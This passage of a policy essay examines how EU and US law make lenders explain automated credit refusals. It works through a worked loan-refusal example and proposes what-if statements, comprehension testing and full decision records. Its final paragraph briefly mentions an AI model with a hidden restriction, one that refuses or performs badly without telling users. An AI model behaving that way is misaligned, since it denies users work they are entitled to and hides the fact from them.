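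The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how different data would have changed the result. This is a suggestion, so a company may explain the result in another way. Less than two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the finance industry's trade association that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough. The explanation must concern the individual case, and a company that breaks this rule risks a fine.

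The judgment is the clearest legal statement so far that a complete answer can fail as an explanation. But courts apply the "concise and intelligible" standard afterwards, as they do the buried facts doctrine, so a company cannot know in advance how long its explanation can be.

### Four reasons for a refusal

US lenders have a more specific duty under Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons, or at least notice of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, calls for the principal reasons. It sets no fixed number, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

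The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it used and include every principal one. The lender must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit.

The commentary requires much less explanation of what the reasons mean. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. An applicant who reads "number of credit cards" would not learn whether she has too many or too few. The notice may also appear on either side of the form.

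Even a careful lender may send two lists that look alike. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors behind it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit. These factors do not count as the lender's own reasons, so a notice could contain four reasons and five factors, and an applicant might try to fix the items on the wrong list.

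The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these duties apply to lenders that use complex algorithms and to the bureau's own sample forms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, lenders could not use the excuse that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The bureau has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* gives May 12, 2025 as the withdrawal date for the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular in the same batch.

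The bureau withdrew the 67 guidance documents because of a general policy against issuing guidance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them. Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation, and the commentary makes no exception for opaque models. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, although they no longer have the bureau's explicit warning about AI.

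### Whether the AI Act's right to an explanation applies yet

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including judging whether individuals are creditworthy. According to a guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even if a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only fully automated ones. The deployer owes the explanation, and the system's provider must supply the information behind it in the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.

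In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new timetable does not mention it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that provisions outside the amendment keep their existing dates, so on a literal reading Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026.

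A bank could dispute this with two arguments, neither of which the Act's amended text settles. It could point out that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It could also rely on the amended Article 111 (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. That exemption seems wide enough to include Article 86. Before the EU adopted the delay, Laura Caroli, one of the Act's negotiators, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely (quoted in Soares, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026).

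Even if the right exists now, it may be hard to use. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) connects the new dates to Article 26(11), which will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Until that duty applies, a refused applicant may not know that such a system was involved, and the bank may not have the provider's information. For a fully automated refusal, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

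| Law | Protection against overload | What a deployer might still try |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A formula or a list of every step is not enough | Explaining only the facts that make its decision look good |
| Regulation B | Principal reasons only, with advice to give no more than four | Naming a factor without saying how it counted |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation must be clear and cover the main elements | Arguing that the right does not apply yet |

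### One refusal, two notices

Suppose a woman applies to a US bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank's scorecard adds up points for 38 facts about her. She needs 600 points and gets 560, mainly because her credit file shows a $2,000 loan as unpaid, although she repaid it in March.

The table shows where she lost the most points, compared with applicants who barely passed and with all applicants. On the other 33 facts taken together, she did better than those who barely passed.

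| Factor | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid loans | 20 | 65 | 58 |
| Card balances | 45 | 75 | 70 |
| Income relative to the loan | 60 | 72 | 69 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| Recent applications for credit | 48 | 54 | 53 |

An overloaded notice might read:

> Our proprietary scorecard evaluates 38 characteristics by means of logistic regression. Characteristics contributing to the outcome of your application include length of residence, age of oldest account, recent bureau inquiries, length of employment, revolving utilization, requested principal relative to verified income, status of closed-end tradelines, depth of file and account mix. Weightings are subject to periodic recalibration.

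The notice lists the unpaid loan seventh of nine factors, as "status of closed-end tradelines", the credit industry's term for the record of loans with a fixed repayment schedule. Even a reader who understood the term wouldn't know that the bank thinks she owes $2,000. A US court might well object that nine factors cannot all be principal reasons, but the commentary sets no maximum and allows lenders to name factors without explaining them. In the EU the notice would probably fail, because it doesn't explain how the bank used her data.

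A usable notice could say:

> We have refused your application for $10,000. You scored 560 points and needed 600. These are the main reasons, with the points you lost compared with people who barely passed.
>
> 1. Unpaid loan (45 points). Your credit file shows a $2,000 loan from 2023 as unpaid. If it showed the loan as repaid, you would have scored 610 and we would have approved your application.
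> 2. Card balances (30 points). You owe $4,500 on your credit cards. If you owed $500, you would have scored 605 and we would have approved your application.
> 3. Income relative to the loan (12 points). A change in this alone would not have been enough.
> 4. Time in your current job (8 points). A change in this alone would not have been enough.
>
> If any of these facts is wrong, send us proof within 60 days and a member of staff will review our decision. You can also ask for the full list of factors.

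She can now see that the main reason is a mistake, and she knows what to send. An applicant who did owe the $2,000 would know what to pay off first. Nobody has tested these two notices on readers, so the second would still need to pass the kind of test described earlier.

### Ranking the reasons

A long list can hide an important reason, so the law should make deployers list reasons in order of importance. Regulation B's commentary lets lenders choose the method and accepts either of the comparisons in the table. Both give the same top three reasons for this applicant. The fourth is her time in her job if the bank compares her with people who barely passed, but her recent applications if it compares her with everyone. The difference is harmless here, but if the reasons were closer in importance, a bank could pick whichever method kept an awkward one off the list. A regulator should therefore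 make each lender choose one method and keep to it.

A bank could also evade a ranking by splitting a reason, much as the lender with the forty-page contract split its fee. Suppose the scorecard divides the unpaid loan into five items, such as its age and its amount, and each lowers the applicant's score by nine points. Card balances and income would then rank first and second, and two of the loan items would fill the other two places, even though the loan as a whole lowered the score most. The remedy is to count everything that comes from the same fact as one reason.

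A strict cap of four reasons could hide a fifth that matters. In the example, the first four reasons account for 95 of the 101 points in the table, so leaving out the rest matters little. But another applicant might lose five points on each of twelve factors. Any four would explain only a third of her refusal, and if she fixed all four she might be refused again. Regulation B avoids the worst of this because its limit of four is only advice, and a lender may not omit a principal reason. An AI law could copy that and also require the notice to state how much of the result its reasons explain. An accurate notice would tell the second applicant that twelve small factors counted against her about equally.

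The commentary cites no experiment to support the number four. Four is a sensible default, but only a test on refused applicants could show whether three or six would help them more. Some decisions need fewer. If a bank automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name that factor, and listing three more would only distract from it.

### Saying what would have changed the result

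A bank that only has to name a factor can obscure its reason for rejecting an applicant with a phrase like "status of closed-end tradelines". This is much harder if the bank must complete the sentence "We would have approved your application if...", because it has to mention something about the applicant that she can recognise as true or false.

This also helps answer the objection that a simple account can be false. The bank's statement that she would have scored 610 is a prediction about its own system, so an inspector can test it by correcting the loan entry and running the system again. If an inspector checks 100 notices chosen at random and finds no false statements, probably fewer than 3 percent of all notices contain one. A deployer that can only estimate how much each factor mattered can still rerun its model with one fact changed.

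But a true statement can be selective. The bank could leave out the sentence about the unpaid loan and tell the applicant only that she would have passed with smaller card balances. That would be accurate, but it would make her own spending look like the cause of the refusal and give her no reason to check her file. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a scoring company can choose the examples that make its decisions look best, and that outsiders without access to the model would struggle to notice. A rule should therefore require the statement for every listed reason, starting with the most important, so that the deployer can't choose which reasons to explain.

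Two companies would have had to cooperate to tell CK what would have got her the contract. Dun & Bradstreet calculated her score, but the phone operator presumably decided what score was good enough. The AI Act could solve this problem, since Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision and Article 13 requires the provider to help, but the provider's duty is not yet in force.

A what-if statement does not guarantee that the applicant will be approved later, because the bank may have changed its model by the time she returns. It also cannot show that a factor is fair. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if she had owned a newer car understands the decision, but may still have good grounds to object to it.

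### Putting the answer in a fixed place

Regulation B lets a lender print its reasons on the back of a form. A stricter rule would require the first page to give the decision, the main reason, what would have changed the result, and how to contest it, in that order and before any advertising or legal text. A US notice should also list the factors behind the credit score separately from the lender's reasons, under a heading that identifies them.

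Reasons for a refusal are harder to standardize than mortgage terms or ticket prices, but applicants have much the same questions each time, so the headings can stay fixed while the content changes. A standard form can tempt people to tick the nearest reason on a list when the real one isn't there. Lenders that do this already break their duty to describe the factors they actually used. The form should have a blank line for reasons that aren't on the list.

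### Proof that readers understand

A deployer could satisfy all these rules and still write a confusing notice. Lauren Willis, who proposed testing a firm's real customers, wants the law to regulate what customers understand instead. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog compares this with pollution law, which can limit a factory's emissions and let the owner decide how to meet the limit. A regulator might require that 80 percent of a random sample of refused applicants can name the main reason and say how to contest the decision.

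Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, describes the penalties Willis has in mind. Regulators could investigate the firms with the worst results, or treat a missed benchmark as an unfair practice in itself. Courts could refuse to enforce any contract term that customers systematically misunderstand. That last penalty has no direct equivalent here because a refused applicant has no contract. The closest substitute may be to make the bank reconsider the application of anyone whose notice failed the test.

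The law could impose this on some firms first. As a modest first step, Willis proposes that the regulator demand proof of understanding when it settles a case with a firm that has deceived people. Tushnet (2017) quotes a later version, in which a court orders a firm to end the confusion it has caused and lets the firm choose how, rather than issuing detailed orders that the firm could get around. Willis (2023), in *Customer Confusion Audits*, looks for lessons in how the United States already uses evidence of consumer confusion.

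The obvious objection is cost. A test with three groups of 260 readers, at $20 a reader, would cost $15,600. That is $1.56 per refusal for a bank that turns down 10,000 people a year, but $78 for a lender that turns down 200. Small lenders could use a standard notice that the regulator has tested once for everybody, and pay for a test only if they want to change it.

A benchmark could also punish the wrong firms. A lender whose applicants struggle to read English would score worse than its rivals even if they all used the same notice. The regulator could allow for this by sending the standard notice to a random half of each lender's refused applicants and the lender's own notice to the other half. A lender would then fail only if its own notice scored worse than the standard one.

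Willis expects performance standards to make firms simplify their products, not just their wording, according to an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension*. A bank that cannot get applicants to understand its refusals might switch to a simpler scoring model. Applicants would benefit if the simpler model were about as accurate, but would be worse off if it turned away more people who would have repaid. Willis's case for these standards is strong in theory, and over-the-counter drugs are an encouraging precedent, but nobody has shown that the standards work for AI explanations.

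### A full record for people who can check it

If the law requires only a one-page notice that a layperson can follow, experts won't get everything they need. Langenbucher and Bauer make this objection to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. They read it as denying people access to the formula because they would not understand it, and point out that professionals could translate the formula, audit it or use it in court.

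The judgment need not have that effect. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough, so a company could still supply one alongside a readable explanation. The GDPR also lets supervisory authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. If a company claims that information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that an Austrian law generally exempting trade secrets from people's requests for information was invalid. But these powers help only if the authority has time to use them, and CK's dispute was already more than five years old when the Court ruled.

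The law should therefore require the deployer to give the applicant the short notice and keep a full record of the decision. The record should include the data used, the model version, the score, every factor and the method used to rank the factors. An inspector should be able to rerun the decision from it. Without this record, nobody could test the bank's claim that a corrected file would have scored 610, or find the fifth reason that the notice left out.

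Langenbucher and Bauer would go further and have a neutral public body with direct access to the model write the explanations. The deployer could then no longer choose flattering examples, but the body would need staff and computers for every system it covers. It would be cheaper to let applicants appoint an expert to read the record in confidence. EU trade secrets law has a precedent for this, since a court that restricts access to secret evidence must still give access to at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

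The AI Act has parts of the second layer. The amended text requires providers to give authorities technical documentation in "a clear and comprehensive form". That duty, like Article 13, is on hold until December 2027 for systems such as those used for credit scoring. The EU's AI Office can also order companies it supervises to explain their AI systems, and can fine them for misleading answers.

Requiring a full record in addition to a notice creates a new place to hide facts. A bank could mention an applicant's unpaid loan only in the full record, then say it had disclosed everything. The law should require the notice to include any fact likely to change what the applicant does, regardless of what else the record contains.

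System cards could use the same division. Experts can use the detail in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a customer mainly needed the sentence about the hidden restriction. A short first part with fixed headings could require the developer to state what the model will refuse or do badly without telling the user, which test results got worse, and what the developer does not know. A page limit alone would not be enough, as the SEC's rule on risk summaries showed. The headings have to require the facts that a developer would rather leave deep in the document.
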